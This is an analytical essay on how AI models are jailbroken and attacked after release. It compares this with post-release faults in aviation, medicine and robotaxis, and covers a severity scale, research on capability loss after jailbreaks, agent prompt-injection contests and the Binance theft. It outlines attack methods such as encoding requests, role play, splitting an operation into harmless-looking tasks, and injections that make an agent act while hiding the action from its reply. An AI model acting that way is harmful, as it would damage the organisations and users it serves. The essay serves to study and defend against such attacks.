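The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the decision but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

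When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same weaknesses, so the classifier probably does little to stop an attacker from finding them. The classifier would matter more if someone used the technique on code that only Fable 5 could break.

Moussouris had written that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. The first claim was too strong if Anthropic's figure is right. The second has more support, because the company concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

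The same trade-off lies behind Anthropic's safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a million requests of which 100 come from attackers:

| Cut-off | Attackers' requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow margin | 10 | 20,000 |
| Wide margin | 1 | 100,000 |

The wide margin stops nine more of the attackers' requests but also blocks 80,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 9,000 for each attacker's request it stops. This is worthwhile if one of the nine would have let an attacker shut down a hospital, but not if the attackers could have got the same help with all nine from Haiku 4.5.

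According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. The share that did switch must have been much higher among people who work on security. The open letter described the protections as so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. Anthropic also began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and said this had real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

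A wide margin also produces more jailbreaks, because every harmless request that a developer blocks is another that somebody can unblock and announce. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, in this minor category of jailbreaks that unblock harmless requests. That explanation is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, which decides where the margin ends and harmful requests begin.

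### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, which it is developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
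| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do as much | It significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | One weakness | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
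| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted person keeps | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one. When the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and assigns CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

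Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while one that produces a standard database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

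Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a free record-keeping tool that a huge number of programs used. An attacker could take over a server through it, and it became public in December 2021. The scoring works like this:

1. Suppose that in December 2021 somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool can yet find. The attacker gains a way into a vast number of computers, so the capability gain is high and the jailbreak gets a serious rating.
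2. Suppose that somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets it to find the same flaw. Every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero.
3. Scoring stops there and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, although the model has done exactly the same thing in both cases.

In terms of the scale, the two sides disagreed about how much capability Amazon's jailbreak added. The technique was easy to use and needed no rare knowledge, so it would probably score high on ease and discoverability. Those scores don't matter if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do as much, because the capability gain is then zero. But they would make the jailbreak alarming if it could have reached abilities that only Fable 5 had.

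Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can understate the harm, though, because a flaw that many tools can find may still be unrepaired. Most careful organisations had repaired Log4Shell by the time every scanner could detect it. But if five companies' models can all find a flaw that nobody has repaired, a jailbreak that lets a sixth model find it scores low, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model added nothing, even though attackers can still use the flaw.

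The security firm 0DIN scores jailbreaks differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to how many developers and models a technique works on, 30% to how many subjects it works for, and 30% to how dangerous the answers are. A technique that worked on every model and every subject but produced only harmless answers would still score 7 out of 10. This scoring may suit a company deciding which jailbreaks to test for first, but it measures harm less well because it ignores what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak.

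### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbroken model may be less useful than the original. It might have to decode a request, play a role and write its answer in an unusual format while working on a hard problem. Researchers call this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". If the tax is high, an attacker who jailbreaks a very capable model gets only mediocre help from it.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the tax, or loss of capability, from 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from skilled attackers, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and members of government red teams. Nineteen encoded the request, and the other nine used methods such as role play. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, and compared the results with the same model's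 scores without a jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when the researchers let it reason at length. It still did better than an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on every set of questions.

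How far scores fell depended heavily on the kind of jailbreak. Role play and similar methods lowered the score of every model above Haiku 4.5 by less than a tenth. Putting the question in code lowered scores more, partly because weaker models often failed to decode it. Stronger models could usually decode it but still lost some ability to reason. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 21.8% on the set of science questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on questions that mainly tested recall.

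An attacker also has to get past the classifiers. For the three models that had them, Zhu and colleagues compared how often 25 harmful biology requests got through with how much ability the model lost:

| Kind of jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Ability lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text found by the AI Security Institute's automated method | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
| A request disguised as official work | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
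| The more complicated codes | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Almost none | Varied |

Most attackers therefore have to choose between a jailbreak that the classifier stops and one that makes the model noticeably worse. An attacker can avoid this choice by using the institute's method, but that takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and assumed that a loss on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones. They found a much larger loss, 40% on average, when they tried some of the jailbreaks on a many-step task with Opus 4.6. They call this result preliminary. It doesn't hold for every jailbreak, since the best one from OpenAI's automated search barely lowered GPT-5.6's score on long hacking tasks.

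The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. All four work at Anthropic, and the study makes the company's own classifiers look beatable, so its interests give no reason to doubt the result.

### Misuse that people have documented

The best-documented case of actual misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched for weaknesses, broke into systems and extracted data with little human supervision. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

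The evidence comes from Anthropic's records of the group's accounts, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic's admission that Claude carried out much of the attack makes the basic story believable, although the report also advertised Claude's abilities and the company's monitoring. The attackers mostly used ordinary hacking tools, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The attackers seem to have gained speed and scale more than any new technique, so a definition of harm that counted only new techniques would leave out those gains.

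Other attackers don't need a jailbreak. North Korean operatives with little programming ability have used AI to hold engineering jobs at large American companies. A request for help with routine coding looks innocent and usually is. Some attackers can also use a model with weaker safeguards. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration.

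The only public evidence of harm from Fable 5 itself is the unexplained suspicion about a Chinese-linked group. But criminals leave little evidence, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety.

### What a count of jailbreaks can say

0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three successive Anthropic models. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the test. Even so, a drop this large is good evidence that somebody with a collection of old jailbreaks would have found Fable 5 much harder to break. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for it in July supports the same conclusion.

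The number of jailbreaks a model has is a poor measure of danger. A model with one jailbreak that unblocks every kind of cyberattack is far more dangerous than a model with 100 that each unblock some harmless debugging. A hundred jailbreaks may also be small variations on one idea, and a single fix would stop them all. Because a wide safety margin creates more minor jailbreaks, a developer could lower its count by blocking fewer requests, without making anyone safer.

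The number of headlines is also a poor measure of harm. Two days after Fable 5 returned, a researcher claimed on X to have broken it again, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026), which described the reports as rumours. To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know which requests the jailbreak unblocked, how good the answers were and whether a weaker model would have given them anyway.

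Most of what the public knows about how much harm the exploits made possible in the Fable 5 case comes from Anthropic. The company ran the comparison with weaker models, measured its new classifier and reviewed its own logs for misuse. It also had a great deal to lose, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that another shutdown remained a threat to those plans.

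Anthropic's account has some outside support. Moussouris read Amazon's paper and reached a similar view. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a financial reason to play the jailbreak down, but Jassy, its chief executive, raised it with the government anyway. Amazon's concern was therefore probably sincere. However, Jassy had told Bessent that the concern extended to every leading company's models, and the government restricted only Anthropic's.

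## Whether the pattern holds in aviation, medicine and driving

When the US government stopped Claude Fable 5, it had no settled procedure for dealing with a flaw in a released model, but governments have dealt with flawed aircraft, drugs and cars for decades. Their makers test them far more strictly than a game studio tests a game, and users still run into problems the tests missed.

Most problems found after release in aviation, medicine and driving are rare faults that wide use exposes, such as a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, rather than exploits that someone looked for. But some people do work against a product's protections. Some drivers fool the system that checks whether they are watching the road because its reminders annoy them, and a few people attack a product to do harm or to make a point. Rare faults are the best documented, and researchers showed in the early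 1990s why testing can't rule them out.

### A billion hours without a failure

The best-known reliability target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds because large fleets fly so many hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that if one system on each aircraft just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could cause a crash.

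A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so testers would have to wait a long time to see even one:

| Copies tested at once | Expected time until one failure |
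| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, thought developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

A test without failures doesn't help much either. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for someone with no prior opinion of a program. After it has run for T hours without failing, that person should put the chance of another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours, this gives an even chance of another 1,000 and about a one in a million chance of another billion. An engineer may have good reasons to expect better, but then nearly all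 of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than the test.

Developers can try to avoid this problem by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on fewer than 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard. Finding the 23rd would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

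Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how slowly such testing improves reliability. During one period of testing on a military-style command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repair.

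### Backup programs that fail together

Engineers protect aircraft against worn-out parts by installing spares, and they can protect against software faults in a similar way. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours.

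The assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently is hard to defend. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to get the same ones wrong.

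Testers can't easily measure how often the three versions in a very reliable system fail together. If they failed together once in ten million hours, more than three times as often as they would if their failures were independent, testers would need over 1,000 years to have a reasonable chance of seeing it.

The same doubt applies to a chatbot's layers of safeguards, and it is stronger there because attackers search for requests that defeat several layers at once.

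### Grounds for trust other than testing

Engineers therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. They keep designs simple and make as few changes as possible to proven ones. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should plan a system from the start so that others can analyse it mathematically, which means keeping the number of interacting parts low. A language model has billions of interacting numbers, and nobody designed them individually.

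A company's good record is less reassuring about its next product than one might expect. If its last eight products all met the target, and we knew nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would still give the next one a one in ten chance of missing it.

A product can still be more reliable than its developers can prove. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People could be sure of that record only after many exchanges had been in use for years.

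In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier work and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted. Developers of language models face much the same problem, since they can easily run millions of prompts, but the automatic grader may be wrong, as FAR.AI's sometimes was.

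### How far a driverless car has to drive

Cars have a much lower standard to meet than aircraft, because human drivers crash fairly often. Americans had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they did as well or better:

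| What the developer wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no worse than human drivers', if the test cars have no cases at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as humans' | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended simulation, limited pilot schemes, and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more, but thought some uncertainty would remain even then.

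Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, as of June 2026. Waymo found that over those miles its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By Kalra and Paddock's figures, that is easily enough driving to detect a difference in injuries, since detecting even a 20% improvement would take only 161 million miles. It is just short of the minimum needed to draw a conclusion about deaths, and that minimum assumes that no one dies.

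Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The company also keeps changing its software, so the miles were driven by a series of slightly different versions. Still, a gap of 82% leaves a lot of room for error, and the evidence that the cars injure fewer people is strong. Waymo could collect most of that evidence only by carrying the public, which is roughly what we would expect if release is a stage of testing.

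### Side effects that drug trials miss

Drug companies have to test drugs on people before approval, but the trials are small compared with the number of people who later take the drugs. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues, 2020) covers the main trials behind new drugs approved in the US. For drugs approved from 2015 to 2017, these trials had a median of 467 patients, about 280 of whom received the new treatment, and lasted 24 weeks.

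Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 280 people has about a 76% chance of including no such case. If a million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them. Companies often run more than one trial, but the share of approved uses that rested on at least two main trials fell from 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% in 2015–2017. A six-month trial, however large, also wouldn't reveal harm that takes two years to appear.

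Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often new risks emerge. They followed all 222 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly 12 years. According to the abstract of their 2017 study, which katheride reprinted in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event. The events were:

- 61 new boxed warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind
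- 59 safety communications to doctors and the public
- 3 withdrawals from the market

The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, much longer than the hours or days that users need to jailbreak a chatbot. A jailbreaker sees at once that an attack has worked, while doctors may have to compare thousands of patients to tell a side effect from an ordinary illness.

The 32% figure makes drug testing look worse than it is, because most of the events changed how doctors used a drug rather than removing it from the market. The painkiller Bextra was one of the drugs withdrawn (Christensen, 2017, *Nearly a third of FDA-approved drugs had problems, study finds*). A warning also means that somebody was watching for problems, and a comment in MDedge described the number of warnings as a sign that the FDA was doing its job well.

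Downing's results give some support to the investment view. Safety events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline and for drugs with accelerated approval, which companies can get based on early signs of benefit. But drugs with the quickest reviews, under 200 days, had fewer than half as many events as others. Perhaps the FDA finishes quickly when the evidence is clear. These are only correlations, and drugs for very serious illnesses may be riskier no matter how long anyone studies them.

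*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a later safety action, at a median of 2.2 years. This rate is much higher than Downing's, but it includes ordinary additions to the list of warnings on the label, which Downing did not count. If we count only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, the rate is at most 23% (12 of 52 drugs).

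Mooghali and colleagues also found that safety actions were more common when the FDA had required the company's follow-up studies to analyse safety (92% compared with 62%). The FDA may have required this where it already had doubts. Companies may also have found more problems because they looked harder, which is a familiar problem with counts of jailbreaks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, as WHYY reported in *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The crashes killed 346 people.

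Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 Max, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set it off repeatedly. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing had expected pilots to deal with such a malfunction even if they didn't know MCAS existed. The article summarises an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, who also found that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Boeing employees had done some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

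The fault came to light in ordinary use after the plane had passed the official tests, which fits the numbers view. But more test flights might not have exposed it, because a test pilot who knows about MCAS can't show how a pilot who has never heard of it will react. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's staff put most of the blame on "faulty technical assumptions", a lack of openness at Boeing and weak oversight. If they are right, the crashes support the investment view more than the numbers view, because Boeing could have found and fixed the problem before release by questioning one assumption about pilots.

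The case also shows a weakness in the advice to change a trusted design in small steps. The MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so it seemed to be the kind of gradual improvement that engineers prefer. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and a small addition can change how an aircraft behaves in an emergency. OpenAI's case for releasing models in small steps has the same weakness.

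The aircraft kept flying for more than four months after the first crash. Regulators worldwide grounded it only after the second, and it was still grounded when the committee's staff finished their report in September 2020.

### Waymo and the construction zones

On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent this. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that in November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on another stretch of freeway, and that one appeared to try to get past a police patrol that was holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

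California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The company then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year. By the end of the month Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one without a fix ready, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

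Waymo knew about this fault and changed its cars, but the same kind of incident happened again within six months. Construction zones can be laid out in countless ways, so a repair that handles the closures in May's incidents may not handle the next one. Although this is a rare fault and not an exploit, model developers have the same problem with reworded jailbreaks.

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is consistent with the November order, because an average over 270 million miles, most of them on city streets, is weak evidence about an uncommon situation in which a car might hit a road worker. The department could stop one activity, name the fault, and require Waymo to show that it had corrected it, without deciding whether robotaxis are safer overall than human drivers. The order against Fable 5 was much less specific.

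### People who work against the safeguard

Some cars can steer and brake by themselves on a main road but need the driver to keep watching. They check for a hand on the wheel or track the driver's eyes with a camera. Some drivers who disliked the reminders to pay attention bought gadgets that defeated the check, and in 2018 the US road-safety regulator told the seller of one to stop selling it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen its checks, after the regulator had investigated crashes involving inattentive drivers.

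These drivers resemble people who jailbreak a chatbot because its refusals annoy them. They found the check annoying and had no wish to crash. Only a few had to work out how to fool it, since everyone else could buy what those few came up with. Carmakers could have foreseen all this before millions of people used the cars, but a stricter check also interrupts attentive drivers more often, just as a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests.

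Deliberate attackers are rarer. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco who opposed the spread of robotaxis discovered that a driverless car would stop if they put a traffic cone on its bonnet, and stay there until somebody took the cone off. They posted videos, and other people copied them. Stopping was a sensible safety measure, because driving with an unknown object on the bonnet would be more dangerous, but the protesters used it to block the street.

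Something similar has happened in aviation. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one of these doors to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

Reliability figures don't help predict cases like these. A failure rate of one in a billion hours applies only when dangerous circumstances arise by chance. If someone can cause them on purpose, their natural rarity matters little. Even if a car has driven a million miles without anyone putting a cone on its bonnet, we can't tell from that record what will happen once people want to stop it.

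### What limits exploits in these industries

Aircraft, drugs and cars have protections that would make exploits rarer in any product. A public chatbot lacks most of them:

| Protection | In the older industries | In a public chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted inputs | A flight computer reads sensors and a fixed set of controls | Users can type or upload nearly anything |
| Few and trained users | Pilots need licences, and many drugs need a prescription | Usually anyone can open an account |
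| Redundancy | Spare parts that mostly wear out separately | Several safeguards, which one attack may defeat together |
| Mandatory reporting | Companies must report accidents and serious side effects | Developers mostly choose what to disclose about jailbreaks |
| Power to ground or recall | Regulators have established powers and procedures | The developer can switch the model off, but the government's role is unsettled |

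Restricted inputs are probably the main reason users find fewer exploits in aviation and medicine. A passenger can't send instructions to the flight computer, and a patient can't change what the company puts in a pill. Robotaxis are the exception, because anyone on the pavement can change what their sensors detect, and strangers found an easy exploit and spread it by video.

Training is a less reliable safeguard. It did not save the pilots of the 737 MAX, who had not been taught about the system that was failing, and it did not stop a trained co-pilot from crashing deliberately. Licensing does limit how many people are in a position to attack, but a chatbot open to the public has no such limit. Developers come closest to licensing when they reserve a model for vetted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

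The table leaves out a difference in motive. Airline passengers and patients are usually the ones hurt when the product fails, so they want the protections to work. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to attack a company's computers suffers nothing if the attack succeeds. This is a large part of why many people start looking for weaknesses in a new chatbot within hours, while millions fly every day without doing so in the aircraft.

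Developers could copy reporting more easily than the other protections. Doctors, pilots and companies report single cases to a regulator, which can then see patterns that no single hospital or airline would notice. Some laws now require AI developers to report the most serious incidents, but these laws generally don't cover a jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Aviation authorities, by contrast, also collect reports of near misses.

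Regulators can remove a product from the market, but they don't do so often. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 78 drugs withdrawn in the United States between 1955 and 2026, or about one a year. In one respect a chatbot is easier to recall than a drug or an aircraft, because its developer can shut it off for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But nobody can shut off a model that people have already downloaded.

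## Whether the pattern holds when language models run consequential systems

Unlike a flight computer, an AI assistant that reads a company's inbox can receive instructions from anyone with an email address. This matters little if the assistant can only write summaries, but companies increasingly use agents, which are language models that can also act. The software around the model gives it a list of tools for tasks such as sending messages, running code or making payments. The model generates a request to use a tool, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

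When somebody jailbreaks a chatbot that can only produce text, such as the Chevrolet dealer's, a person still has to act on the answer, but a jailbroken agent can take the harmful action itself.

### Two contests

In March 2025 Gray Swan opened a month-long public contest for attacking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 invented settings with simulated tools. In one setting, contestants had to get an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records.

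They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of them got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed on every kind of task the contestants attacked. The researchers also compared attacks made by talking to the agent with prompt injections:

| What the contestants wanted | Success by talking to the agent | Success by prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
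| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are per session, so they are higher than the share of attempts that worked. Prohibited actions were the hardest to get by asking and the easiest to get by injection. This makes sense because developers have mostly trained models to refuse users' requests, but the contestants chose their own targets, so the comparison isn't controlled.

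Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single attack per task broke between 20% and 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attacks per task, most models failed on nearly all tasks. These were the contest's best attacks, so an attacker without access to the collection would do worse. Reasoning before acting made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

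A second contest gave attackers the harder goal of making an agent do something harmful while keeping any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. For example, a marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the day's summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

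An attacker who can send many emails has a good chance of succeeding even at a rate of 0.5%. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The rate also varies widely between tasks. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, the rate in those 13 was about 1.4%, and at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. In the other 24, an attacker might never succeed. A company choosing what to delegate to an agent would learn more from the results for each task than from the average.

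The number of successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, whereas exploits in OpenBSD slowly ran out. But contestants often reused a method that had worked, so they may not have kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate. In the clearest case, one person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer that tests its agent only with attacks that beat weaker models could therefore see every attack fail and wrongly conclude that the agent is secure.

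Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers help that real ones rarely have. Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they got only one turn, so they couldn't adjust to the agent's reply. More recent models do better, though Gemini 4 Argon still fell for some of its own prompt injections.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, sets out the company's account of what happened:

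1. In June, an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's team.
2. In September, the hackers contacted a software engineer about a fake job. During the second interview they told the engineer to download an assignment, which contained malicious code. Binance's security software missed it, and the hackers could now replace legitimate tools with malicious ones.
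3. By 20 October they were using this device to take control of two others.
4. By 29 October they had reached the tools that manage the company's cryptocurrency wallets. They used stolen credentials and an internal service that authorises transfers to send out almost $400 million. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed, and then about 50 more transactions.

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among five techniques the attackers combined. People disagree about how much the tooling mattered. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's use of AI was the only new thing about the theft and that the other steps didn't require AI. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, attributes the hack to "vibe coding", or employees letting AI write their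 programs. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead emphasized the attackers' use of AI, according to Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.

The headline about vibe coding is hard to support. The coding tool in June was bait, and a fake video-conferencing program would have worked just as well. Binance replaced the affected device, and the hackers got in three months later through a job interview.

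Segal's point is stronger, but its importance depends on how the hackers used the tool. If they hid instructions in something it read, they did in a real theft what the contestants did in simulations. If they already controlled the engineer's device and swapped the tool for a malicious copy, the theft was closer to ordinary hacking, and a model that resisted every prompt injection wouldn't have stopped it. Greig's account of the second step fits the swap better. If the hackers did swap the tool, the Binance theft shows how much damage someone can do through software that a company trusts, but it is a weak example of an exploited language model.

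It also supports the view that attackers succeed by making many attempts. Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. If each of 58 attempts has a 2% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 69% of the time.

### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has let companies try using AI to prescribe medication, which sounds more dangerous than an AI tool at an exchange. Around the start of 2026, Doctronic began using an AI system there to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In October, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Utah can waive some of its own rules for such trials.

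Both systems are narrowly limited. Doctronic's system can only renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Nolla's chooses from a set of approved topical treatments and passes anything else to a clinician.

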